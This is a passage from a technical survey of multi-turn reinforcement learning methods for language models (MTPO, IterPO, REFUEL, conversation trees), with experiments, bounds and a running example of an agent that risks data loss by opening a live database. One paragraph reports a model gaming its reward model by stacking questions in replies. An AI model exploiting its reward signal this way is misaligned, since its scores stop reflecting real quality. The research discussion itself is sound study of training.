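The main experiment, Education Dialogue, simulates a teacher explaining a topic such as photosynthesis or the Cold War to a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, which the teacher doesn't know at first, and may become anxious, rude or disengaged if the lesson doesn't match it. Gemini Ultra wrote whole conversations, which Lang and colleagues used to train two small T5 language models, one as the teacher and one as the student. Gemini Ultra also provided the preferences, comparing two conversations by how clearly and enthusiastically the teacher presented the material and whether the student felt free to ask questions.

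The experiment included two single-turn alternatives to MTPO. In one, Gemini saw two possible replies by the teacher and judged which would lead to a better interaction. This is turn-level feedback in which the judge is explicitly asked to look ahead. In the other, the T5 models continued the conversation from each reply and Gemini compared the finished conversations, which is a branch comparison. A third alternative, multi-turn RLHF, used whole-conversation preferences, as MTPO does, but first turned them into Bradley-Terry scores.

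Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each pairing of the main candidates. With a teacher of 770 million parameters, the best version of MTPO won 72% of comparisons against the turn-level method and 71% against multi-turn RLHF. With a teacher of 3 billion parameters, those figures rose to more than 90% and 86%. A smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, also evaluated the branch method. Multi-turn RLHF beat the RLHF version of the branch method in 59% of comparisons, and the best version of MTPO beat it in 63%. The branch method and the turn-level method were about equal.

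These results favor whole-conversation training, but they don't isolate the effect of the feedback. The MTPO teacher kept producing new conversations as it improved, while the single-turn methods relied on reward models trained in advance. Lang and colleagues point out that an estimate of a reply's value becomes biased once the policy changes, so branch comparisons might have done better with fresh continuations. No people rated the lessons. Gemini provided both the training labels and the main evaluation, so the experiment measures how well each method matched Gemini's preferences.

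The second experiment used Car Dealer, an existing simulation in which the model tries to sell a car at the highest possible price. The price gives each conversation a score, so Lang and colleagues could check how much is lost when training uses only which of two conversations was better. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 with preferences computed directly from the prices, and 58.6 with a preference model trained on such comparisons in advance. Multi-turn RLHF, also with a preference model trained in advance, reached 53.2. Comparisons were nearly as useful as prices in this simple task, where a single number determined which conversation was better.

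### Good endings after bad decisions

When the trainer has only a run's final result, it can reward a bad decision that happened to turn out well. This happens in the 60% of live-database runs that end without harm. Suppose the trainer subtracts the average score of 0.775 from each run's score and applies the difference to every step. Each step then gets +0.225 in a harmless run and −0.775 in a harmful one, so most runs that open the live database make the agent more likely to open it again.

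The harmful runs are fewer but have a larger effect. In 200 runs, about 100 open the live database. Sixty of these end well and push that choice up by a total of 13.5, while the other forty push it down by 31. The net is −17.5, or −0.175 for each run that opens the live database, which is exactly the advantage of that choice. For the copy, 95 good runs and 5 bad ones add up to +17.5. The average update is therefore correct, even though the trainer doesn't identify step 2 as the decisive one.

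The drawback is that training also pushes every other choice in these runs up and down. Suppose that at step 3 the agent either lists the files or reads a manual, with equal probability and no effect on the outcome. The pushes on "list the files" cancel out on average, but after 200 runs they typically leave a remainder of about 4 either way, which is small compared with the expected push of 17.5 against the live database. After 20 runs, the expected push against the live database is 1.75 and the typical remainder for an irrelevant choice is 1.3. A long run contains dozens of irrelevant choices, so some of them will likely be pushed as hard as the live database. Smaller risks are much harder to learn. If the live database raised the chance of data loss from 5% to only 6%, the trainer would need more than 4,000 runs before the expected push matched the typical remainder.

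Comparing runs in pairs adds another inefficiency. If the trainer pairs runs at random, only half the pairs contain one run with the live database and one with a copy. In 59% of those, both runs end the same way. So only about one comparison in five provides evidence about step 2, though 93% of those favor the copy. Trainers still use pairwise judgments of runs to train agents, as in MOSAIC.

### Is one label per run enough?

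*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses the main objection to whole-run feedback, which is that one label for fifty steps gives little information about any of them. The paper proves that this handicap can be smaller than it appears. It assumes that each step's reward depends on the current state and action, and that a run's score is the sum of these rewards. The learner receives every step's reward under *process supervision* but only the total under *outcome supervision*.

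The learner has $n$ runs from an old policy. It chooses the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums best match the observed totals, then uses it to predict the expected score of a new policy $\pi$. If the true reward function is among the candidates in a set $\mathcal{R}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

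where $J$ is the true expected score, $J_{\hat r}$ is the predicted one and $H$ is the number of steps. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the old policy did. By this bound, doubling the length of the runs while keeping $C$ fixed requires at most eight times as many runs for the same accuracy. Such polynomial growth is what Jia and colleagues mean when they call outcome supervision statistically no more difficult.

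Errors in the learned function can cancel out within a run. For example, the function could overrate the first half of every run and underrate the second half, and the totals would still match. This is not a problem when many different histories lead to the same state and the future depends only on that state. Each history can then be followed by any of the same futures, so its error would have to cancel against the errors in all of them. That is possible only if the errors are nearly constant, and a constant shift does no damage.

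The theorem also avoids a much larger coverage term. Suppose an old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, a new policy always takes the first, and the choices don't affect the next state. The new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the first action at any single step, but $2^{20}$ times, or about a million times, as likely to take it at all 20. Earlier analyses depended on the ratio for the whole run, whereas this theorem depends only on the ratio for single steps.

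Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences between whole runs, provided judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. The error bound then includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible total scores. When one run is far better than another, nearly every judge prefers it, so the labels no longer indicate how much better it is.

The guarantee is weaker for language models because the state of a dialogue normally includes the entire history, so two different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in the usual token-by-token setting, the step ratio then essentially becomes the whole-run ratio, which can grow exponentially. Small updates limit this growth, which is a good reason to collect new runs often. For example, if training makes no reply more than 10% more likely than before, the ratio for a 20-turn conversation stays below 7.

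The theorem also doesn't compare whole-run labels with the judgments of a turn-level judge who looks ahead, because its step labels are the rewards earned at each step. Step 2 of the database example earns no reward, so this kind of process supervision gives no more information about that step than the final score does.

### When early signals fade

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, arrives at a much more pessimistic result. Suppose we want to know whether step $t$ was sound or contained an error. The two possibilities lead to different distributions over the situations the agent may be in after that step. Emadi measures this initial difference by a quantity $\Delta^2$, the chi-squared divergence, and assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of it. The difference that remains in the final outcome is then at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$, and a test with a total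 error rate of at most $\epsilon$ needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

runs, as long as the remaining difference is no greater than 1. If we instead fix the number of runs, we get the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which a step can still be evaluated:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million runs and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, this is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 for $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the number of runs adds fewer than seven steps when $\eta = 0.9$.

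Signals fade because different situations can lead to the same next situation. For example, if customer data are either safe or at risk, and each step of a run changes which one with probability $p$, then $\eta = (1-2p)^2$. After 20 steps, about 0.01% of the original difference remains if $p$ is 10%, and 45% remains if $p$ is 1%.

Emadi's result doesn't conflict with that of Jia and colleagues, because the two concern different quantities. Jia and colleagues ask how many runs suffice to predict a policy's expected score with a given accuracy, while Emadi asks how many it takes to detect the influence of one early step. If that influence shrinks exponentially, the required number of runs has to grow exponentially. Emadi instead explains the apparent disagreement by noting that Jia and colleagues' theorem requires bounded coverage, while coverage in these long processes grows exponentially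 with length. That can't be the whole explanation, because the decay bound also applies when a trainer evaluates a policy on its own runs, where the coverage ratio is 1.

If a step barely influences the outcome, its advantage is close to zero, and failing to learn about it usually lowers the expected score only slightly, at least under the current policy. But a decision that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 could matter more than everything else the agent does, even though it hardly changes how often runs succeed.

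This decay should affect harmful commitments less than other early mistakes, because the effects of such commitments tend to persist. Opening the live database raises the chance of data loss from 5% to 40%, and if those are the final rates, the number of steps in between doesn't matter. The bound is most restrictive where later steps repair or obscure what an earlier one did. We don't yet know how quickly this happens in real agent runs, because Emadi tested the decay formula only on artificial chains with ten states, and the tests with language models covered other parts of the theory.

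When signals fade, intermediate checks help. A check at step 50 lets us evaluate step 40 after 10 steps of decay instead of at the end of the run. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks minimize the number of runs needed for the hardest step if all steps lose information at the same rate. With $\eta = 0.7$ and the million runs from above, a 100-step run needs at least three checks. The person or program checking must look at something relevant, such as whether the agent is connected to the live database.

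### Turning final scores into scores for turns

A trainer can also use the final scores to learn the value of each turn. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, propose learning these values from logged conversations. Their method, IterPO, suits a company that deploys a chatbot, collects conversations for days or weeks, and trains the next version. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* presents the same idea under the name Iterative GRPO.

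The trainer labels every model reply in the logs with the conversation's final score, optionally reduced for each remaining turn, and then trains a network to predict this label from the prefix and the reply. Because the label varies between similar cases, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average label, which is the Q-value. The trainer then runs single-turn GRPO from the logged prefixes with this network as the reward model, without having to continue the conversations.

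In the database example, an ideal network would assign 0.60 to opening the live database and 0.95 to making a copy. For a group with two replies of each kind, GRPO computes an advantage of −1 for each live-database reply and +1 for each reply that makes a copy. The fitted Q-function's predictions draw on all the logged runs, which removes most of the luck in single final scores.

A classical theorem explains why improving single replies improves whole conversations. Suppose that at every prefix the new policy's replies have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's. Then using the new policy for the first turn and the old one for the rest can't lower the expected final score. The same argument applies when we also use the new policy for the second turn, then the third, and so on to the end. The guarantee requires exact Q-values and no deterioration at any prefix, whereas GRPO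 improves the average over the prefixes in its training data.

Jia and colleagues prove that adding up the Q-values over a conversation can make a clearly inferior policy look best. Suppose a support chatbot can offer a quick fix, which always leads to a final score of 0.6, or begin a diagnosis, which scores 1 if completed and 0 if abandoned. The current model always chooses the quick fix and would abandon any diagnosis. Over two turns, the Q-values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the quick fix and 0 + 1 = 1 for beginning and completing the diagnosis. The advantages add up to 0 for the quick fix and −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 for the diagnosis, which correctly ranks the diagnosis higher. Summing advantages works in general because their total over a run equals, on average, the improvement over the current policy. IterPO avoids the problem by comparing only replies to the same prefix.

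Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated negotiations. Two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct bargained, and only one of them learned. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations. A formula scored the final deal and reduced the score by 10% for each additional turn. The table shows average scores on new scenarios. KTO learns from good and bad examples, and here each message's label depended on whether the conversation ended in a deal. Single-turn GRPO ignored all later rewards.

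| Negotiation | Initial model | KTO with final labels | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a used item | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Terms of a job offer | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Terms of a joint project | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

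IterPO had the highest average in five of the six tasks, even when compared with several methods not in the table. Its lead over single-turn GRPO was negligible in the price negotiation and largest in tasks with several issues to trade off. Part of the improvement came from reaching deals sooner, but the quality of the deals also rose in all six tasks. The comparison with KTO is somewhat unfair, because KTO was trained only on whether there was a deal, not on how good it was. In two of the tasks, the trained model revealed its own priorities less often and made more use of what its partner had revealed, although training did not directly reward these tactics.

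The Q-function's accuracy depends on the logs. If an agent almost always opens the live database, the network has few examples of making a copy, and its score for that reply is mostly a guess. Jiang and colleagues suggest making the deployed model more varied, for example by assigning it random personas, but the logs then come from a different policy and the trainer has to correct for this. Very long or unpredictable conversations also make the final scores noisier, and a model that never succeeds provides nothing to learn from. In safety training, the network can learn about a harm only from runs in which that harm occurred. The trainer can get direct evidence about a neglected alternative by going back to a prefix and trying the alternative from there. REFUEL, a related method, does this by sampling a pair of continuations from the same prefix.

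## Comparing two continuations from the same point

REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*, collects its training data in four steps:

1. The model in training holds a conversation with a user, and the trainer picks one of the model's turns at random.
2. The trainer resets the conversation to the prefix of that turn, and the model writes a second reply.
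3. The model and the user continue from the second reply until the conversation ends.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

Branching a ten-turn conversation into two continuations at a randomly chosen turn takes 15.5 replies on average, compared with 20 for two separate conversations. Returning to the branch point is easy in a chat because the model only needs the text so far. An agent that works on real files also needs those files back in their earlier state, so the trainer has to run it on a system that can restore them.

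### From two final scores to one update

Let $m$ and $m'$ be the two replies to the prefix $h$, and $R$ and $R'$ the final scores of the two conversations. Q-values are average final scores, so if the current policy $\pi_t$ produced both continuations independently, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R - R' \mid h, m, m'] = Q(h,m) - Q(h,m')$$

The difference in final scores is thus an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values at the first turn where the conversations diverge. The estimate from a single pair can be far off, but the errors average out over many pairs. Luck before the branch point affects both conversations equally, so it cancels. If the reward model scores every conversation with a certain opening too high by the same amount, that error cancels too.

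In the database example, suppose one branch makes a copy and the other opens the live database. In 38% of such pairs, only the copy branch ends without harm. In 3%, only the live branch does, and in the remaining 59%, both end alike. The difference in scores is 1, −1 and 0 in these three cases, so its average is 0.38 − 0.03 = 0.35, which equals the gap between the Q-values of 0.95 and 0.60.

The next task is to turn this difference into an update. Gao and colleagues want a new policy with high Q-values that stays close to the current one:

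$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(h,m)\right] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\eta$ sets how large a move the trainer allows. This problem has a known solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(m \mid h) = \frac{\pi_t(m \mid h)\,e^{\eta Q(h,m)}}{Z(h)}$$

Replies with higher Q-values gain probability, much as in MTPO. The *partition function* $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible reply. However, it is the same for all replies to one prefix, so it disappears when we take logarithms and subtract the equation for $m'$ from the one for $m$:

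$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(m \mid h)}{\pi_t(m \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(m' \mid h)}{\pi_t(m' \mid h)}\right] = Q(h,m) - Q(h,m')$$

The trainer doesn't know the right-hand side but has an unbiased estimate of it. REFUEL therefore trains the model to minimize the squared error

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(m \mid h)}{\pi_t(m \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(m' \mid h)}{\pi_t(m' \mid h)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

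As with IterPO's Q-function, minimizing squared error fits the model to the average, so over many pairs it learns the difference of 0.35 even though no single pair shows it. An exact update raises the probability of making a copy from 50% to about 59% with $\eta = 1$, and to 97% with $\eta = 10$.

The term in brackets also appears in the DPO loss. DPO uses only which reply won and raises its odds relative to the other, while REFUEL sets a target for how much those relative odds should change. If both conversations score the same, the target is zero and the odds should stay as they are.

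Only the two replies at the branch point enter this loss. If the agent lists files at step 3 of a harmful continuation, that choice makes the final score noisier, but the update doesn't discourage it, whereas GRPO with one score per run would. The trainer also doesn't need a second network to estimate values. The drawback, as Jiang and colleagues point out, is that REFUEL needs a pair of continuations for every prefix, and therefore a user who is available during training.

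### Who wrote the prefix?

Many training sets contain conversations written by people or other models. The usual way to apply a single-turn method to them is to treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt. The model then learns to respond well after someone else's turns, but in use it has to continue from its own. Statisticians call this mismatch between the inputs in training and in use *covariate shift*. An agent trained on the logs of a careful engineer may never see a prefix in which it has already opened the live database, so it may never learn what to do next.

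Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much this can matter. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the average difference between the replies of the trained model and those of the policy behind the data, measured at turn $i$ on the data's own prefixes. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single turn, the expected total rewards of the two policies over $H$ turns satisfy

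$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

An early difference counts more because it changes all later prefixes. If $\varepsilon$ is the same at every turn, the sum is $15\varepsilon$ for 5 turns and $210\varepsilon$ for 20, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The formula bounds differences in both directions, including improvements over the data, so it only shows how large the damage could become. Wang and colleagues present it as proof that training on fixed histories severely degrades dialogue, which is a stronger conclusion than the bound supports.

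Who writes the prefixes and whether a reply's score covers what comes after it are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse. A trainer can take prefixes from a dataset and still have the current model finish the conversation from there. The model can also write its own prefixes while the reward model scores each new reply immediately. Gao and colleagues tested all four combinations.

The paper calls training with immediate scores "last-turn" training. Early turns are trained too, because the conversations had between one and five turns, so the last turn could be any of the first five. The scores ignore everything after the new reply, which makes this turn-level feedback with a reward model as the judge.

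### What REFUEL achieved

In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on conversations that started from UltraInteract's problems. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played the user, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the conversations. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test problems, judging after each of five turns. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over the turns. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. REBEL is the single-turn method from which REFUEL takes its squared loss.

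| Prefixes | New replies | Score covers | RLOO | DPO | REBEL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Dataset | This reply | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Dataset | Current model | This reply | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Current model | Current model | This reply | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Dataset | Current model | Rest of conversation | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Current model | Current model | Rest of conversation | – | – | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

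With the REBEL loss, letting the model write its own prefixes added about 2.5 points, whether or not the score covered the rest of the conversation. Scoring the rest of the conversation also added about 2.5 points with either kind of prefix, so doing both seems better than doing either alone. RLOO did better with dataset prefixes when the score covered the rest of the conversation (50.2) than with self-written prefixes when it didn't (48.0). This is an exception to Gao and colleagues' claim that methods with self-written prefixes consistently beat those with dataset prefixes.

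The method in the fourth row resembles the branch method that did no better than turn-level feedback in Lang and colleagues' teaching experiment. Here the model produced fresh continuations, and the method beat immediate scoring on the same prefixes, by about one point with DPO and by clear margins with the other two losses.

REFUEL's advantage appeared later in the conversation. Its win rates over the five turns were 55.2%, 53.4%, 58.8%, 57.2% and 58.6%. REBEL with dataset prefixes and immediate scores started higher, at 60.0%, and fell to 48.4%. We would expect this if REFUEL gives up some appeal in the first reply for a better conversation afterwards, but differences in the training data could also explain it. About 54% of the training conversations with dataset prefixes and new replies had only one turn, compared with 20% for REFUEL, so the models that got worse in later turns had also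 seen far fewer long conversations.

The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging over five turns reduces this only somewhat, because the five judgments of each dialogue are not independent. Gao and colleagues emphasize that their 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at turns 4 and 5. Over all five turns, however, the larger model was ahead, with 61.2 against 56.6, and even the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 55.4.

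In a second experiment, no model played the user. The user's messages came from the datasets in a fixed order, whatever the chatbot had said. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons against the original model, and the REBEL variants won between 78.6% and 80.2%. On UltraInteract the gaps were much larger:

| Method on UltraInteract | Win rate | Reward-model score |
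|---|---|---|
| REBEL, dataset prefixes, this reply | 70.4 | 0.93 |
| REBEL, own prefixes, this reply | 73.4 | 0.82 |
| REBEL, dataset prefixes, rest of conversation | 34.4 | −0.25 |
| REFUEL | 79.6 | 0.87 |

Covariate shift from dataset prefixes can't be the whole reason for the 34.4%, or for RLOO's similar 33.3% in the same condition, because REBEL with immediate scores also used dataset prefixes and reached 70.4%. Combining dataset prefixes with full continuations also worked well on the Anthropic dialogues. The models that failed got low scores even from the reward model used to train them, so the training itself probably went wrong. REFUEL's lead of about six points over REBEL with its own prefixes is a more informative comparison.

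### How much foresight did this test?

Gao and colleagues drew the length of each conversation at random from one to five turns, then picked the branch point at random from those turns. As a result, 46% of the branch points were at the last turn, and on average only one more exchange followed the branch point. REFUEL can in principle assign credit over dozens of steps, but this experiment tested it over four at most.

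The simulated user was also undemanding. It was prompted to predict the user's next question, so it couldn't give up or leave. Although UltraInteract includes known answers, a reward model provided the training scores and GPT-4 judged the results.

In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the user asks for the smallest number of square tiles that will cover a floor 8 m 47 cm long and 7 m 77 cm wide. The correct answer is 13,431, since the largest tile that fits both sides exactly is 7 cm wide. The REFUEL model misreads 7 m 77 cm as 877 cm and answers 933. The simulated user then asks about other tile sizes, and the model keeps using the wrong floor area in four further replies. Gao and colleagues include this dialogue because the model builds on its earlier calculations while the other models keep starting over, but those calculations include the mistake. This is only one example, but it shows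 that a more coherent conversation can carry an early error forward.

These experiments did not measure harm. Even for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, GPT-4 judged only which dialogue was more helpful. REFUEL's results therefore support using branch comparisons to improve conversations, but evidence on harmful commitments has to come from safety methods such as MTSA, which also uses future rewards.

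### Later tests of self-written prefixes

None of the follow-up work from 2026 repeats the REFUEL experiment, but several studies test whether models should write their own prefixes. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on fixed histories or in live conversations with a simulated user. They scored math problems by the percentage of correct final answers and document editing by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

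| Training | Math | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Live, with a prompted user | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Live, with a trained user | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Live conversations helped with math, although the score of 89.3 had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three runs. In document editing, they made the model worse than it was without training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated user, which tended to accept poor edits that a person would have rejected. After they trained the simulator on example conversations, the editing score rose to slightly above the score for fixed histories. They describe this step as matching the simulator to human behavior, but the example conversations came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, so the experiment doesn't show that the simulator resembles people.

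The same kind of bound applies to errors in the simulated user as to errors in the prefixes. When a model continues its own conversations, it gets realistic examples of its own half of the dialogue, but the user's half may become less realistic. In REFUEL's main experiment, the user was also a prompted model.

Fixed prefixes can work well even for programming agents, which don't need a simulated user because a computer can run their code. *COBALT* (2026) recorded multi-turn programming attempts by a fixed model once, then trained a model on single steps from these recordings. The results were competitive with those reported for methods that generate new runs throughout training. COBALT took an estimated 68 GPU-seconds per training example, compared with 214 for one such method. This approach probably works because tests can check each new attempt immediately, so little is lost by ignoring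 the turns that would have followed.

A model's own prefixes can even be a disadvantage. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, studied small models that learn by imitating a larger teacher at every step. If the student writes the prefix, the teacher may have to continue from a confused history unlike any it would produce, which makes its guidance less reliable. They instead used the teacher's recorded prefixes and sampled early steps more often, because the two models' histories have diverged least there. This method performed as well as training on the student's own prefixes in search tasks, and better in math when the teacher was much stronger than the student. Training was also at least four times faster per rollout.

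REFUEL has no teacher to imitate, so this problem doesn't carry over directly. But it depends on a reward model, which may also be unreliable on unusual conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) offers some evidence for this concern. Its model, trained on its own conversations with a simulated user, exploited the reward model in much the same ways as it had in single-turn training, for example by stacking several questions in one reply. Training on self-written prefixes corrects the mismatch between the conversations a model sees in training and in use, but it doesn't make the reward model's scores more accurate.

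### Alternatives the model never tries

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy $\pi^*$ that the training data *cover*. Coverage depends on two ratios:

$$C_s = \max \frac{P(h \text{ under } \pi^*)}{P(h \text{ under } \pi_t)}, \qquad C_y = \max \frac{\pi^*(m \mid h)}{\pi_t(m \mid h)}$$

$C_s$ is large if $\pi^*$ often reaches prefixes that the model in training rarely reaches, and $C_y$ is large if $\pi^*$ often gives replies that the model rarely gives. Both maxima are taken over all rounds of training, as well as over prefixes and replies. Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error with which the model fits the differences in Q-values. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

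$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \le O\left(H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\epsilon}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the expected score of $\pi^*$ minus that of this policy. More rounds shrink the first term on the right, and more accurate regression shrinks the second. The proof starts from a policy that picks replies uniformly at random, which no pretrained language model does, so the formula is better read as a guide to what affects the gap than as a guarantee for a particular chatbot.

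The proof also shows an advantage of comparing pairs. A model trained on pairs doesn't have to represent how promising a prefix is, which may be a complicated function of everything said so far. For example, if two replies are both worth 1, a model that predicts their Q-values has to predict 1 for each, while a model that predicts the difference only has to predict 0. Gao and colleagues show that their condition for accurate regression is therefore weaker than the one in the standard analysis of natural policy gradient, a related method.

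The coverage ratios matter most for safety. Suppose we want the agent to learn to always make a copy at step 2, and otherwise to behave as it does now. If it currently makes a copy half the time, both ratios are 2. If it makes a copy once in 1,000 runs, both are 1,000, and the second term of the bound becomes 500 times larger. This is because only about one pair in 500 at this branch point contains both choices. In nearly all the other pairs, the agent opens the live database in both continuations, so comparing them gives no evidence about whether it should have. If the agent never makes a copy, the ratios are infinite and REFUEL can't learn that copies are safer, however many conversations the trainer collects.

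Coverage can also shrink during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain policy-gradient training can drive the probability of the best reply close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. In the paper's example, the original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best reply, yet training can take exponentially long to recover it. A penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't prevent this.

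For example, suppose a model gives a poor reply worth 0 in 10% of cases, a decent reply worth 0.9 in 80%, and the best reply, worth 1, in 10%. Plain policy gradient changes each reply's raw score in proportion to the reply's current probability times its advantage. That product is 0.064 for the decent reply and 0.018 for the best one. The decent reply's score therefore rises more, and the best reply becomes less likely even though the average reward goes up. The exact update that REFUEL is meant to approximate multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, then rescales. With $\eta = 1$, the best reply rises from 10% to 11.6%.

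Huang and colleagues show that this protection can survive imperfect updates. They analyze a version of REBEL in which the current model writes both replies, which is REFUEL's loss for a single turn. If the regression is accurate enough, then for most prompts the model keeps giving the best reply at least half as often as the original model did. Their full guarantee assumes that the reward and the model's raw scores are both linear functions of fixed features of the text. It also covers only single replies, not whether a model will keep reaching the prefixes where a safe choice is available. In practice, the developers of the Kimi models used a related squared loss that compares each answer with the average reward instead of with a second answer.

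If the agent never makes a copy, preserving rare alternatives won't produce that choice, so the trainer has to add it, for example by prompting the agent to be careful or by having a person write the step. Gao and colleagues say their method and its analysis could easily include data from other sources. The current agent still has to finish the run after the added step. If it has never worked on a copy, it may do so badly, and the first comparisons will then understate how much safer working on a copy could become with practice.

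## Assigning credit over a tree with many branches

REFUEL splits a conversation once and compares two endings. A trainer can instead try more than two replies at a branch point and split each continuation again, which produces a tree with dozens of endings. An early reply then has many final scores below it, which the trainer has to combine, usually by *backing up* the scores. Working from the endings toward the opening request, the trainer gives each branch the average value of the branches directly below it.

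### Two replies and six endings

Suppose a model can give reply A or reply B, and it then finishes the conversation three times from each. The endings after A score 1, 1 and 0, and those after B score 1, 0 and 0. Averaging these scores gives estimated Q-values of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The value of the prefix they share is the average of the two, 1/2. Each reply's credit is its Q-value minus the prefix's value, so A gets +1/6 and B gets −1/6.

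The trainer can treat the next turn in the same way and compare each ending with its *siblings*, the other endings that follow the same reply:

| Path | Final score | Credit for A or B | Credit for the ending | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then success (two runs) | 1 | +1/6 | +1/3 | +1/2 |
| A, then failure (one run) | 0 | +1/6 | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| B, then success (one run) | 1 | −1/6 | +2/3 | +1/2 |
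| B, then failure (two runs) | 0 | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/2 |

An ending that scores 1 earns a credit of +1/3 after A and +2/3 after B, because most continuations of A succeed anyway, while success after B depends more on what the model does next. The model therefore learns to recover from B without learning to choose it, since B itself gets negative credit. If the trainer instead gave every turn in a run the same credit, choosing B would earn +1/2 in the successful run.

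The credit for an ending doesn't show whether the position before it was good or bad. In the table, the largest positive credit belongs to a turn that follows the worse reply. If all three endings after a reply fail, each gets a credit of 0, and only the credit for that reply reflects the failures. This is appropriate if the reply was a harmful commitment, but the tree must branch there. If the database agent's tree first branches after the agent has opened the live database, every ending shares that choice, so no comparison within the tree can give it negative credit.

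### Branching at every turn

*Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025) uses sibling comparisons to train a model to interview patients. Each interview has two questions from this model, and a second model simulates a patient with a known illness. GPT-4o then generates a diagnosis from the conversation, which another instance of GPT-4o scores 1, 0.5 or 0. The cases come from US medical exam questions.

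A tree has many more endings than first questions, and averaging makes the credits for first questions smaller. Savage therefore normalizes the credits separately at each depth. Dividing the example's credits by the standard deviation at their depth, as GRPO would, changes those for A and B to ±1 and those for the endings to ±0.71 and ±1.41. Early turns then have about as much influence as late ones. But with only two replies, any difference between them becomes ±1, even a tiny one due to luck.

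Savage compared the tree with unbranched training, allowing 20 questions per case in both conditions. The tree had four first questions with four follow-ups each, which gave 16 diagnoses to learn from. The unbranched version split the 20 questions among ten separate interviews, which gave ten diagnoses. The table shows the percentage of possible points on new cases.

| Model | Before training | Unbranched | Branched |
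|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 45.4 | 49.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 45.5 | 36.2 | 48.8 |

Branching improved both models by three to four points. With Ministral, its lead over unbranched training was much larger, mainly because unbranched training made that model worse. That decline may be due more to the training settings than to the lack of branching. Savage tried to improve the unbranched version by first training the model to imitate examples or by adding a penalty for drift, but neither raised its accuracy.

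The branched Llama model also asked more open questions than the unbranched one. Three medical professionals rated questions from 100 conversations on a scale from 1 (open) to 5 (narrow), and the branched model averaged 2.7, compared with 3.1 for the unbranched one. An open question, such as whether the patient has noticed any other symptoms, is useful only through the answer it gets, so a tree should help a model learn to choose such questions.

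A full tree quickly becomes too expensive. With four options per turn, a conversation of ten turns has more than a million endings.

### Branching at a few random steps

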